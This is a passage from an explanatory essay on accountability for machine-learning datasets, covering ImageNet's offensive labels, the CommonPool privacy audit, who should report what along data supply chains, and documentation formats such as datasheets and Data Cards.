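# Who should disclose what about machine-learning datasets, and to whom

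## What is an account of a dataset, and who is it for?

A machine-learning dataset is a collection of examples, such as photographs, sentences or medical records, used to train a computer model to do a task or to test how well it does it. A model also learns the errors and prejudices in its training examples. Most of the people who rely on a dataset, and most of the people classified by a model trained on it, had no part in making it. Accountability for datasets concerns who has to explain how a dataset came to be as it is, and to whom.

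ImageNet shows why this is awkward. A research team built it in 2009 to illustrate the nouns of English with photographs, and it became the standard collection for teaching computers to recognise objects. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) describes the process. The team took its vocabulary from WordNet, a database of English words that psychologists and linguists at Princeton had begun in 1985. It looked up each noun on image search engines, where about one result in ten was correct. It then paid more than 50,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for piecework, to pick out the pictures that matched each noun from over 160 million candidates. The finished collection had 14,197,122 images under 21,841 headings.

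Of those headings, 2,832 were for kinds of people. The team had removed every term whose WordNet definition carried a warning word such as "derogatory" or "slur", but offensive terms that WordNet had not flagged remained. Some ten years later, Yang and colleagues had twelve graduate students read the list. The students marked 1,593 headings as unsafe, either because they were insulting in themselves or because they were likely to offend when applied to a stranger. These covered 600,040 images. Of the remaining 1,239 headings, only 158 named something that a photograph can show, which excludes headings such as "philanthropist". Outside the team, the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen had also been examining the labels. Their *Excavating AI* (2019) describes a child in sunglasses labelled "failure, loser" and a young woman on a beach towel labelled "kleptomaniac".

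If the woman had come across her picture in 2012, she could have asked several parties about it, but it is hard to name one that plainly owed her an answer. The WordNet lexicographers had written the word. The ImageNet team was the curator, the party that selects and assembles the data. The Mechanical Turk workers were the labellers, a university website was the host from which others downloaded the dataset, and laboratories around the world were the developers who trained models on it. She could have read how the filter for offensive terms worked, but she would also have wanted to know who looked at what it let through, and why a collection for recognising objects needed the heading at all.

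### The life of a dataset

Developers usually divide a dataset into three parts. They train a model on the training set, compare versions of it on the validation set, and measure the final version on a test set that it was not trained on. ImageNet-1k, the most popular selection from ImageNet, has over a million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Since the test labels are not public, researchers mostly report results on the validation set.

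A fault in a training set teaches the model something false, while a fault in a test set distorts the measure used to judge the model. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, found that every image labelled "canoe" in the validation set shows a kayak, and that 34 of the 50 planetarium images show the same building in Buenos Aires. A model could therefore score well on planetariums by recognizing that one building. Some images also appear in both the training and validation sets, so a model's score partly reflects images it was trained on.

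*Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues, 2021) borrows from software engineering a five-stage model of a dataset's life, with a separate document for each stage. In the requirements stage, people decide whether new data is necessary, what it will be used for and what it should contain. In the design stage, they plan the sources, categories and labelling rules. They then collect and label the data. In testing, they check the dataset against the requirements and also try to break it, looking for harms nobody had anticipated. Maintenance lasts as long as the dataset does, and those responsible correct errors, watch for drift between the data and the world, and may eventually delete the dataset. Stages can be repeated, since a failed test can send people back to the requirements. ImageNet's repair came very late in this lifecycle. ImageNet (2021)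 did not announce until March 2021 that it had removed 2,702 of the person headings from the full collection.

The stages matter because a finished dataset rarely shows where it went wrong. WordNet has an entry "sunglass", meaning a convex lens for lighting fires. Kisel and colleagues point out that ImageNet's pictures under this heading are of ordinary sunglasses, which also have their own heading. Perhaps the search engines returned the wrong pictures and the workers approved them despite having the definition in front of them. Perhaps the dataset's designers adopted WordNet's vocabulary without checking which of its distinctions an image search could capture. The fault is visible in the pictures, but identifying its cause, and so whom to ask about it, requires records from the design and the labelling.

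The timing of the record also matters. If a curator states before collection what the data should contain, others can check the data against that statement. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a statement written afterwards describes what the curator originally intended or excuses what was collected.

### Actor and forum

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch scholar of public administration Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify what it did, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than common usage. People use the word for almost anything good in an institution, and Bovens compares it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He was writing about European government. Wieringa (2020), in *What to account for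 when accounting for algorithms*, used his definition to organize a decade of writing on algorithms, and Hutchinson and colleagues applied the same thinking to datasets.

The relation has three phases: the actor gives information, the forum discusses it and asks for more, and consequences follow. The second phase is easy to undervalue, but it might have helped in ImageNet's case. According to Wired (2019), the team attributed the offensive headings to the size of the task, which involved 50,000 workers and 160 million images. A forum could have answered this seemingly fair explanation by pointing out that the workers only matched pictures to headings and did not choose the headings, and that the list of person headings had fewer than three thousand entries, which a dozen students later read. The team may well have had an answer to that, but nobody was in a position to require one.

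Consequences in the third phase can be fines or court orders. They can also be informal, like a ruined reputation, or favourable, since a forum may approve of what it hears. The forum doesn't have to impose them itself. An ombudsman who finds mismanagement usually cannot correct it, but parliament can press the minister who can. Scholars disagree about whether the definition should include this phase, and some would require only reporting, justifying and debating. Bovens includes it because the possibility of a sanction, even one that is never used, distinguishes being held to account from just providing information. This seems right for datasets, since a curator who can stop answering questions and lose nothing by it is providing information only as a courtesy.

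An account is a record or statement in which a party reports what it did with a dataset and why. Not every record is an account, but *Accountability Capture* (2025) observes that any kind of record-keeping can support accountability so long as it helps someone give an account to a forum. A download log or a sheet of labelling instructions can serve as raw material for an account, though it may go unused for years.

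Hutchinson and colleagues call accounts a "necessary (but not sufficient)" condition of accountability, and ImageNet supports both parts of this claim. The labels on its pictures of people were publicly viewable online for about ten years. If transparency were enough, someone would have raised the problem with them in 2010. Wieringa distinguishes an invitation to see for yourself how a thing works from an obligation to tell you how it works and why. Still, Crawford and Paglen could study the labels, and train their own model on them, only because the images were available to download.

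Dataset maintainers can also suspend or withdraw a dataset while giving hardly any account of why. In January 2019 the ImageNet team stopped downloads of the full collection while it studied the problem, and visitors to the site saw a maintenance notice. The team's public explanation is dated 17 September. In the same year Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb, a dataset of about ten million photographs of 100,000 people, after an investigation in the *Financial Times*. Its spokesperson said that the research challenge was over. Crawford and Paglen add that after such withdrawals, existing copies remain in use in other people's systems, while researchers can no longer trace a system's faults to their source.

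Accountability also differs from responsibility and liability. Responsibility can mean a duty or a conscientious attitude, and a curator may have both without answering to anyone. Liability is a legal obligation to pay for a harm or repair it. The third phase may lead to liability, but liability can also arise on its own, as when a company settles a lawsuit without explaining anything.

### The forums

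Hutchinson and colleagues concentrate on the first phase. They ask which actors should provide information about datasets, and what information they should provide for discussion and consequences to be meaningful. Both answers depend on who the information is for, which is the question Bovens asks first. Different forums want different information and judge it by different standards, a difficulty Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. For example, a court wants to know whether the copying was lawful, while an engineer choosing training data wants the error rate and may never ask about the copying.

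The table lists the main candidates. Legal powers vary by country, so the last column shows what each can do where the law or a contract allows it.

| Forum | What it can ask for | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Documents and explanations within the reach of its statute | Fine, order changes, keep a product off the market |
| Court | Records and testimony that bear on the claim before it | Award damages, order a party to stop or to delete |
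| Auditor | Whatever its mandate or contract opens up: design records, samples, test results | Report a finding, which others may enforce |
| Downstream developer | Provenance (where the data came from, how, and with what permission), test results, known errors | Decline the dataset, enforce a contract, report faults back |
| Rights holder, such as a photographer or publisher | Whether a work is in the data, and on what terms | Sue, demand payment or removal |
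| Person in the data | What the dataset holds about them | Complain to a regulator, claim correction or deletion |
| Data worker | The purpose of the task, the instructions, the terms of pay | Refuse the work, organise, complain to a labour authority |
| Researchers and press | What is public, or what someone will hand over | Publish, and so move others to act |

Regulators and courts can compel an answer. Most of the others have to bargain for one or go through a body that can compel it. This is why Wieringa gives the legal system a special place. People with no power of their own can use lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests to demand answers, although exemptions often weaken such requests. Being able to compel an answer doesn't help much without the knowledge to understand it. Judges and lawyers need new kinds of expertise before they can examine a technical system, and *Transparent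 to whom* argues that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience.

Surveillance footage from Duke University shows how people who publish work on a dataset can borrow an institution's power to act. The researchers Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace published work on a dataset of students filmed on their way to class. They couldn't impose anything themselves, but the university could, and it took the footage down. It also emerged that the dataset's makers had broken the terms on which an ethics board had approved the filming. The board had the power to object from the start but seems to have lacked the information it needed to do so.

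The people whose data is in a dataset perhaps have the strongest moral claim to an account of it, but they are the least able to get one. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) holds that anyone harmed through blameworthy action almost always belongs to the forum, the group with the power to demand explanations. This is persuasive as a statement of what people deserve, but it does little for a woman who doesn't know her photograph is in the dataset.

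### Is the general public a forum?

Developers and curators often put what they disclose on a public website, but that may not make everyone who can read it a forum. Bovens does not count information given to the public at large as an account, because an account has to address somebody in particular, and doubts whether interest groups and citizens' panels qualify as forums when they cannot pass judgement or impose consequences. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) treats the public as a third party alongside the actor and the forum, with courts often deciding when the public contests a harm.

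ImageNet offers a partial test. In September 2019, Crawford and Paglen were running a website, ImageNet Roulette, where people could upload a photograph of themselves and see which of the dataset's person labels a model gave it. Axios' *The world through AI's eye* (2019) reports that some got "woman", some got "microeconomist", and many got something racist. Days later, news broke that 600,000 images would be removed from ImageNet, and *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images* (Ruiz, 2019) presented this as the result of the art project. If so, public outrage acted as a sanction.

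The dates suggest that the publicity did not prompt the work. Yang and colleagues say they began it on their own initiative in September 2018. Downloads had stopped by January 2019, and they submitted their technical report for review that August, a month before the publicity. The publicity may have led them to explain the work sooner, since they posted a summary while the report was still under review, but this is a guess.

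There is evidence that publishing an account can affect the people who give it even when few readers act on it. School inspectors in Britain and the Netherlands put their reports on the internet, and Bovens notes that few parents seem to act on the detailed findings. Head teachers still feel increasingly obliged to account for themselves in public, presumably because parents might act. But unlike a parent, who can move a child to another school, a person whose picture is in a training set cannot remove it from models already trained on it. A published account is useful to that person mainly if it is also read by someone who knows enough to find the fault and can bring it before a body with the power to act.

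## Who knows what about a dataset, and who should report it?

ImageNet's curators paid people to look at its images, but the curators of today's largest image datasets look at very few of theirs and get them from parties who collected them for some other purpose. Different people and organisations therefore know different facts about such a dataset, and most of them have never dealt with one another. It makes sense to work out who is able to report each fact before deciding who should be responsible for reporting it.

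DataComp CommonPool is a convenient example because its curators published their method and outsiders later examined the dataset. Researchers released it in April 2023 for academic work on choosing training data. It contains 12.8 billion image-caption pairs. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) traced how personal information gets into the dataset and where it goes next. They distinguish eleven roles in this process, though one party may fill several.

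### From a web page to a model

Suppose a job-seeker puts her CV online. She knows what it contains and whom she meant it for. The website's owner sets the terms of use and can ask crawlers, the programs that copy web pages automatically, to stay away. Owners usually do this through robots.txt, a file of instructions that has no legal force. Neither the job-seeker nor the owner can know who will copy the page in five years, or which other sites will repost it.

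Common Crawl, a non-profit, copies web pages in bulk and publishes the archives. It knows which addresses it visited and when, it decides how to crawl, and it obeys robots.txt. It cannot know whether people photographed on those pages agreed to appear there, or what others will build from the archive. Orr and Crawford (2024), in *The social construction of datasets*, interviewed 18 dataset creators, including an engineer at Common Crawl who was the only person with the technical ability to collect and release the archive. The engineer left users to decide "whether they can do what they want in their legal context".

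CommonPool's curators took image addresses and captions from Common Crawl's archives of 2014 to 2022. Many sites began to refuse crawling for AI only in 2023, so the lack of a refusal before then is weak evidence of consent. The curators downloaded 16.8 billion images, then removed those that their software marked as obscene or toxic and those that also appeared in standard test sets. They also ran a face detector so that users could blur the faces it marked. They chose the sources, the filters and the licence, and they knew how each filter worked. But nobody can view all 12.8 billion images in CommonPool, so they could learn what the images showed only by sampling. In the datasheet, a document describing the dataset, they warned that it was "highly likely" to contain sensitive data.

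They released a table of web addresses, captions and technical details. Anyone who wants the images has to run a script that fetches them from the original sites. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, hosts the table. It decides what to host and can count downloads, which had passed 2.2 million when Hong and colleagues wrote. It also offers a tool that lets people search for their own data and ask for its removal. But the images never pass through Hugging Face, so it cannot know which ones a given user received.

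The developer who runs the script knows that, as well as whether it switched off the blurring and which models it trained. Outsiders mostly don't know these things. Hong and colleagues could not establish whether any popular commercial model had used CommonPool. Its curators meant it for research, but their licence for the table permits commercial use. LAION-5B, an earlier dataset that overlaps heavily with CommonPool, was used to train the image generators Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen, although its makers had advised against using it in products without careful investigation. The deployer, who may know only the model's name, is at the end of the chain, along with the people the model is used to assess. They could include the job-seeker, if an employer screens her application with a model trained on her CV.

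### What the audit found

In April 2025, Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of CommonPool (12.8 million samples) using the download script's default settings. They extracted text from the images, ran a standard personal-information detector on that text and the captions, and checked the hits by hand because many were false alarms.

The auditors searched for words such as "resume" and "cover letter" and found 3,634 images that they could still download. Of these, 805 showed a legible document that was not an obvious fake. For 168 of those, the auditors found a real person online, usually on LinkedIn, who matched the document on at least three details such as job title, city and graduation year. Scaling up from the 168 gives an estimate of between 136,000 and 200,000 such documents in the whole dataset. Some documents disclosed a disability, a religion or a criminal record, and some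 gave the birth dates of the applicant's children. The auditors also found credit cards with their security codes, passports, driving licences, and a photograph of an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption.

The auditors tested the blurring by running Amazon's commercial face detector on 100,000 random samples. It reported a face in 1,445 samples where the curators' detector had found none. The auditors checked these by hand and confirmed human faces in 854, which implies that CommonPool contains 100 to 119 million images with unblurred faces. Most of these faces are tiny, and few people could identify anyone from them. Still, 52 of the 854 samples came with a name, and 48 clearly showed a young child.

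These are lower bounds, since the text searches were mainly in English and the count excluded CVs without a public profile. Six researchers used off-the-shelf tools and a thousandth of the data to find out that the dataset contained passports and roughly how many. Creators of large datasets often say what one of the people behind C4, a text dataset drawn from Common Crawl, told Orr and Crawford: "at some point, the dataset becomes too large to audit". That is true of finding every passport in order to delete it, but not of making this kind of estimate.

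### Three barriers to an answer

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability that computers create. Hutchinson and colleagues apply three of them to datasets and set aside the fourth, that software companies claim ownership while refusing liability.

Nissenbaum calls one barrier "many hands". When many people contribute to a harm, the people most visibly connected to it often did not make the relevant decision. One person found their own medical records in LAION-5B and asked for their removal. One of the dataset's makers replied that the website hosting them was responsible, since the curators "are not hosting any of these images". The statement was accurate, but the website had not put the records into a training set. Hutchinson and colleagues propose naming an owner for each stage of a dataset's life. That could work inside a company, where a manager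 can appoint the owners. Nobody has the authority to appoint them when data passes from a job-seeker's web page through a charity and a research group to a laboratory in another country.

Another barrier is that programmers tend to treat bugs as a natural hazard. Hutchinson and colleagues describe a similar problem in datasets, which can have unintended artefacts, such as properties nobody asked for and problems nobody foresaw. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* adds that machine learning makes the excuse more plausible, because statistical systems really do make errors. The maker of a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94% can describe any single misdiagnosis as expected. In CommonPool, the number of unblurred faces was predictable, because the curators had tested their face detector and found that it caught about 90.5% of faces. The detector marks a face in roughly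 a quarter of the images, which amounts to billions of faces, so missing nearly one in ten leaves hundreds of millions unblurred. The curators couldn't have foreseen which faces the detector would miss, but they could have estimated the total and should have reported it.

The third barrier is the use of the computer as a scapegoat. Once people have blamed it, they stop looking for a person responsible, and saying "the data was biased" can have the same effect. The team that made C4 wanted to remove pornography, so it dropped pages containing words from a public list of obscenities. One member told Orr and Crawford that the team used the list unaltered because changing it would have meant "putting our own beliefs about what is and isn't bad" into the dataset. The filter then removed a disproportionate amount of health information for gay and transgender readers. The C4 team, not the list's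 compilers, decided to apply the list to a training set, and leaving it unaltered was also the team's decision.

### How each party passes the question on

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, give a structural explanation for these barriers. They write about AI that companies rent out as an online service, where a customer's product may depend on several suppliers. Each party can see the one it deals with and perhaps one beyond, a limit they call the accountability horizon. A party that cannot see past it doesn't know whom it will have to answer to, and so doesn't know which records to keep. Large suppliers also need any one customer much less than the customer needs them, so they can write contracts that reserve control over the service and disclaim responsibility for what happens when it is used.

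For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. Most recognised that AI could do harm, but they nearly always saw the harm as somebody else's to deal with. A researcher at the top of the chain compared himself to someone who makes equipment for making pipe, which a customer then turns into gun barrels. An engineer in the middle, who built translation demonstrations from ready-made parts, placed "the final responsibility" with the client. A student working on cancer detection did not know how the X-ray machine had produced his images. A summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute connects this to modularity, the practice of building software from parts that people can use without understanding how they work. Modularity saves labour, but it also splits up the knowledge needed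 to answer questions about bias or misuse.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If suppliers disclaim responsibility because doing so benefits them, penalties should change their behaviour. If engineers sincerely believe that someone else is responsible, penalties may only lead them to document that belief better. Widder and Nafus thought their interviewees were sincere, though interviews with 27 people, recruited partly through contacts, cannot establish how common this is. One of their cases suggests that looking at the data can matter more than either incentives or beliefs about responsibility. A client asked an engineer's team for "object tracking". She watched the training videos, which perhaps no one else had done, and saw garment workers on shifts from six in the morning to nine at night. She realised that the system would record their breaks as idleness. The team neglected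 the project until the client went away.

### Four grounds for a duty to report

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. Four grounds seem to matter for the narrower duty of reporting on a dataset: a party has the knowledge, made the decision, profits, or can report most easily.

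Whoever knows about a dataset is the obvious party to report on it, since anyone else would be guessing. But if parties had to report only what they already knew, a curator who never sampled the data would owe less than one who did. Curators already have reasons not to look. One creator told Orr and Crawford that reviewers copy a paper's stated limitations into their reasons for rejecting it. Knowledge can still be a basis for the duty to report if the duty also covers what a party could have found out with reasonable effort, and the CommonPool audit gives some idea of what that includes.

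Only the party that made a decision can give the actual reasons for it. But decisions in these chains are often hard to attribute to anyone. Orr and Crawford report that corporate lawyers dictated the form in which some datasets appeared, though they rarely examined the data, and that the engineers described themselves as carrying out instructions. It would be unfair to make the engineers answer for the lawyers' decisions, but the organisation that employs both can answer for them, at least while it exists.

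Profiting from a dataset is a good reason to make a party pay for an account of it, but not to make that party write it. In fairness, whoever earns money from other people's photographs should bear some of the burden of explaining them. But the companies that earn the most from web data may know the least about where it came from, while Common Crawl and LAION, which know more, are non-profits.

One argument is that whoever can report with the least effort should do so. A curator can describe its filters once, whereas two million downloaders would each have to reconstruct them. But the parties influence how much work reporting takes, and a developer that keeps no records can truthfully say that an account would now be hard to produce. The party that could report most easily may also have the least power, such as a labeller who sees every fault in the data and could be fired for mentioning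 it.

The grounds for deciding who should report conflict less if no single party has to write the whole account. *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) recommends giving each field of a dataset's documentation to the person best placed to fill it in. By the same logic, the decision-maker would explain the decisions, whoever has the facts would report them, and those who profit would pay for the work.

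### Hard cases

The table shows where each ground points in seven awkward situations.

| Situation | Who has the knowledge | Who decided | Who profits | Who can report most cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A curator releases only links | Curator | Curator, or its lawyers | Developers | Curator for the selection, each developer for what arrived |
| A host never looked at the files | Curator | Curator; the host chose to carry them | Host, if it sells services | Host, for versions and complaints |
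| A contract binds a vendor to silence | Vendor | Both parties to the contract | Both | Vendor, if someone releases it |
| A volunteer team has dissolved | Former members | Former members | Present users | Perhaps the host |
| A developer fine-tunes an undocumented model | Each developer, for its own data | Each, for its own data | Both | Each, for its own data |
| A deployer adds its users' logs | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
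| One model's outputs train another | First developer for the model, curator for the selection | Curator | Curator and developers | Curator |

The advantage of releasing links instead of images is that later downloads leave out any picture that has been taken down. But CommonPool's curators had the images when they filtered them, so they can account for the selection regardless of who stores the files. Links also stop working over time. By April 2025, 21.4% of those in the audit's sample had failed, and in about a fifth of these cases the site was refusing access. Developers who ran the script in different years therefore trained on different data under the same name. Each of them should provide a record of when they downloaded the data and what they received.

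A host with many thousands of datasets can hardly inspect them all, and it cannot vouch for files it has never opened. It can still keep old versions of the documentation, publish the complaints it receives and pass them to the curator. If it requires users to register, it may be the only party able to warn those who already have a copy. Such warnings would have been useful in December 2023, when LAION-5B was taken offline after a researcher found images of child sexual abuse in it.

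Suppose a company sells photographs to a developer under a contract that forbids either to name the sources. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests that commercial confidentiality is the most likely reason that knowledge of risks is not passed down a supply chain. The vendor may be unable to speak publicly, but the developer agreed to the clause and can at least report that it trained on data whose origin it is not allowed to disclose. Pushkarna and colleagues found that readers of documentation want to know whether a fact is missing because it is proprietary or because nobody knows it. A regulator could ask the vendor to name the sources in confidence.

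Once a dataset's team has disbanded, nobody can question its members about the data. Even influential datasets can have very few people behind them. The group that produced C4 had nine members, one of whom said that "none of us was the dataset person". The only reliable remedy is for the team to write an account of the dataset while it is still together and leave that account with an institution that will outlast the team. If the team didn't do this, a developer who later adopts the dataset is responsible for having examined it, because using it is a new decision.

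Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, notes that even systems built in-house often rely on complex supply chains, so it is common for one developer to fine-tune another's model. The second developer can describe the data it added. It can also state the original model's name and version, what it asked the first developer, and what answer it got. Requiring it to say more about the original model would encourage it to make things up.

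A deployer that adds its users' logs to a dataset should report them, and every ground for assigning that duty supports this. The deployer became a curator by choosing which conversations to keep, and it knows what it told its users, which the original developer does not. The answer changes if the logs go back to the model's supplier. Cobbe and colleagues observe that some suppliers use customers' data to improve their services, while their contracts say they are merely acting on the customer's instructions. In that arrangement, the supplier chooses the data and should report it.

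Model outputs can reproduce training data, even though no photographer or writer made them. Researchers have used captions from the training data to make Stable Diffusion and Imagen produce near-copies of training images. A face from LAION-5B could therefore turn up in a "synthetic" dataset with nothing to connect it to the original web page. The curator of the new dataset should report which model they used, what prompts they gave it, and how they selected the results, but only the model's developer can say what data it was trained on.

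### Passing information down, or asking for it

One way to join these pieces is to require each party to give the next whatever information it received, along with a record of what it did itself. Common Crawl would supply dates and the crawling permissions it found. The curators would add their filters and measured error rates, the host would add a record of complaints and versions, and the developer would add its download log. This saves work because a curator writes the information down once for every later user. It also informs users who would not have known what to ask. But if one party stays silent or disappears, everyone after it loses the information it should have passed on. A supplier could also comply by giving a warning too broad to be useful.

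The alternative is to require the last party to obtain the information or do without the data. This party is usually a developer or deployer with a product to sell, and a regulator can find it more easily than a dissolved research group. If enough buyers refuse undocumented data, suppliers will have a reason to document it. But asking works only for buyers who have bargaining power or can go elsewhere. Cobbe and colleagues criticised a draft of the European Union's AI Act because it could have made a customer who used a rented system for a new purpose responsible for how somebody else had trained it. The customer could not have complied, and would have had an incentive to pretend to. It may not even know whom to ask, since there is still little documentation of who supplies whom, as *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes.

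CommonPool's curators told users that the dataset was for research and very probably contained sensitive data. A company that read this warning and still trained a commercial model did not break the licence. A duty to ask would have made the warning more effective by requiring the company to find out what "sensitive" covered. But the curators could have told it little, because they had not counted the passports in the dataset either. Duties to disclose and to ask cannot produce information that nobody has, so someone must also have a duty to examine the data.

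The duty to inspect a dataset should fall first on its curator, since one inspection serves every later user, and on the developer if the curator is gone or will not answer. A small deployer renting a model from a very large company can neither inspect the data nor make the company answer. It should be enough for the deployer to keep a record of its question and the company's refusal, which a regulator can then take up with the company.

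## What should an account of a dataset say?

The content of an account of a dataset falls under three headings. Provenance includes the data's origin, its permissions, and what has happened to it since it was collected. Intended properties are what the makers wanted the dataset to contain and represent, and the uses they intended for it. Known problems are the errors, gaps, biases, unlawful content and unsuitable uses that a party has found or heard about.

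Each of these is of limited use without the others. CommonPool's curators could report its sources, its intended use in research and the error rate of their face detector. But unless they also said how many unblurred faces they were willing to release, nobody could tell whether 100 million was more than the curators intended.

### Five documents

Hutchinson and colleagues say who should write and review each of the five documents in their lifecycle, but not which forum should receive it. The last column of the table matches each document with the forum that seems to have the most use for it.

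| Document | Main question | Owner and contributors | Forum it serves best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements specification | Who needs the data, for what, and what should it contain? | Requirements owner, with stakeholders and a reviewer | Regulator |
| Design document | Will an existing dataset do? If not, how will the team meet the requirements? | Design owner, with subject experts and a reviewer | Auditor |
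| Implementation diary | How did the team carry out the design, why that way, and what surprised it? | Whoever runs the collection, with data creators and labellers | Court |
| Testing report | Does the dataset meet its requirements, and is it safe to use? | Data scientist and adversarial tester | Downstream developer |
| Maintenance plan | How will people find and fix errors and stale data? | Maintainer and funder, with people who report faults or contest data | Person in the data |

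The requirements specification describes the properties the team wants the dataset to have. Its template covers uses the team wants to rule out, a few mock examples, the kinds of people to represent and in what numbers, and the compromises the team would accept. The owner also records whom the team consulted about their needs and how it settled conflicts between those needs. Approvers sign and date the document, and a changelog lists later edits. A regulator can use the document to judge the dataset by its makers' standard and to ask whether that standard was high enough.

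Most of the provenance is in the design document, which records the plan, and the diary, which records how the work turned out. Hutchinson and colleagues use a programming example to separate requirements from design. The requirement is that a function must return a sorted list, and the choice of sorting method is a design decision. The design document's template includes a comparison with existing datasets, so an auditor can learn which alternatives the team rejected. The diary resembles the comments that programmers leave in their code. Software logs often show what happened, so the diary entries most worth writing explain why. A team could use a ticketing system that holds up each decision until somebody has justified it. A court looking for the cause of a fault would value these entries because people wrote them before the dispute began.

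Known problems belong in the testing report and the maintenance plan. Testers list each requirement with a result, ideally pass or fail, and a link to the evidence. They list untested requirements separately, with reasons, so that a developer does not mistake an omission for a pass. An adversarial tester adds any unforeseen harms, such as a way to identify someone in the data. The maintenance plan explains how to report an error or contest an entry, and who will respond. These instructions matter most to the people in the data, who may first hear of the dataset years after its release. By then the money for upkeep may have run out, since funders pay more readily for creation.

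This is a lot of paperwork, and Hutchinson and colleagues do not report a trial of it. They warn that stakeholders may be reluctant to commit themselves in writing, and that teams may write requirements to fit a dataset they already have.

### A speech dataset that falls short

Suppose a health service wants an automatic telephone line for repeat prescriptions and commissions a dataset of 50,000 short clips from 4,000 speakers. The owner writes in the requirements specification, dated January, that at least 5% of the speakers, or 200 people, must be over 65. She explains that older patients complain most often that the current system mishears them. She adds that the team may accept fewer regional accents than planned, but not fewer older speakers.

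The design owner writes that no existing dataset has enough older voices. The team plans to recruit 3,850 people through a phone app, and expects about 50 of them to be over 65. It also plans to record another 150 older people at community centres. According to the April entry in the implementation diary, a flu outbreak closed the centres after only 34 people had taken part. The project manager filled the other 116 places through the app to meet the deadline, and he notes who agreed to this.

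In June the testers find that 84 speakers, or 2.1%, are over 65, and mark the requirement as failed. The adversarial tester also finds that these 84 people made only 600 of the 50,000 clips, or 1.2%, because the sessions at the centres were short. The ordinary test would have missed this because the requirement applied to speakers, not clips. In the maintenance plan, the maintainer promises to record more older people by December. The dataset needs 123 of them rather than 116, because each new speaker also enlarges the total. Until then, the maintainer will warn users not to rely on the data for services with many older callers.

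Suppose the team had written no specification and had only described the finished dataset. A careful curator would still report the 2.1%. The missing specification would matter little to a developer, who could compare that figure with its own needs and go elsewhere. It would matter much more to the health service's auditor or a patients' group, who would have nothing to compare the figure with. The curator could tell them that the dataset was always supposed to represent people who use phone apps. The diary would hardly help them, because they couldn't show that a change of recruitment plan broke a commitment if the team had never made one.

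Someone could also lower the target to 2% after the test, so the specification needs dates and a changelog. A forum may reject the target itself. For example, if a third of the line's callers are over 65, the patients' group can ask why the target was only 5%.

Pushkarna and colleagues describe a similar case at Google, where a team labelled the apparent age of people in 30,000 photographs and noted that nearly 40% of the labels were "unknown". Internal reviewers could not tell whether that was acceptable. Further discussion showed that such rates were fairly typical of this kind of dataset, and the team attributed them to how small many of the people appeared, since 30% of the boxes drawn around people covered less than 1% of the picture. The explanation is plausible, but it came after the result. If the team had decided beforehand how many unknown ages it could tolerate, the reviewers could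 have checked the figure against that limit.

### Datasheets, data statements, Data Cards and Croissant

Other proposals put everything into a single document. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, like the ones that accompany electronic components. The dataset's makers read all the questions before collecting any data, then answer each group at the stage it concerns, from motivation and composition to distribution and maintenance. An early version had a separate section on law and ethics, but product teams tended to avoid it, so Gebru and colleagues spread those questions across the other sections. After feedback from lawyers, they also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked instead for facts that bear on compliance.

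A datasheet touches on all three headings, but none of its questions requires a measurable target. The makers of the speech dataset would report their speakers' ages without having to say what ages they had wanted. Gebru and colleagues also did not design datasheets to track versions or to prove what a dataset contains.

Makers may volunteer their intentions anyway. For *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025) read ten datasheets chosen as good examples. On average, they judged 88% of the sentences relevant to requirements, a category that included limitations and conditions of use. But the datasheets were repetitive and mixed requirements with design decisions. The makers of one dataset wrote that it was "believed to be more representative", a claim that would be hard to disprove with a test.

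Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements in 2018 for datasets of language. The makers describe whose speech or writing the dataset contains, which variety of the language they use, and who labelled it, and publish the statement with the data. This would suit the speech dataset well, since the speakers' ages are a standard item. The form has less to offer for photographs, and it leaves out most of what a maintenance plan would cover. (A later form, CrowdWorkSheets, concentrates on the labellers.)

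Pushkarna and colleagues developed Data Cards with 12 teams at Google. The template covers 31 themes, with questions at three levels of detail. A simple question might be whether the data includes sensitive attributes such as religion, and a more detailed one whether the team collected them on purpose. The hardest question is why the team collected them and how that might affect the use of the dataset. Several people write each card together, preferably while the dataset is still being built, although both teams in the published case studies started their cards after the dataset was finished. The cards are for readers who have technical expertise or can call on it, so they leave out the plainer explanations that a product's users would need.

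Croissant is a machine-readable format. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) works with 30 of its fields. Ten hold basic facts such as the name and licence, and the other twenty cover "responsible AI", including collection methods, labelling and limitations. A platform such as Hugging Face can work out the structural information from the data files, but the rest has to come from the dataset's makers or their documents. Because every record has the same fields, anyone can search thousands of records at once or check them automatically for gaps. Croissant has a field for use cases but none that sets a target beside a test result. None of these forms has legal force in itself, unlike the European Union's template for summaries of training content.

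### How complete are the records?

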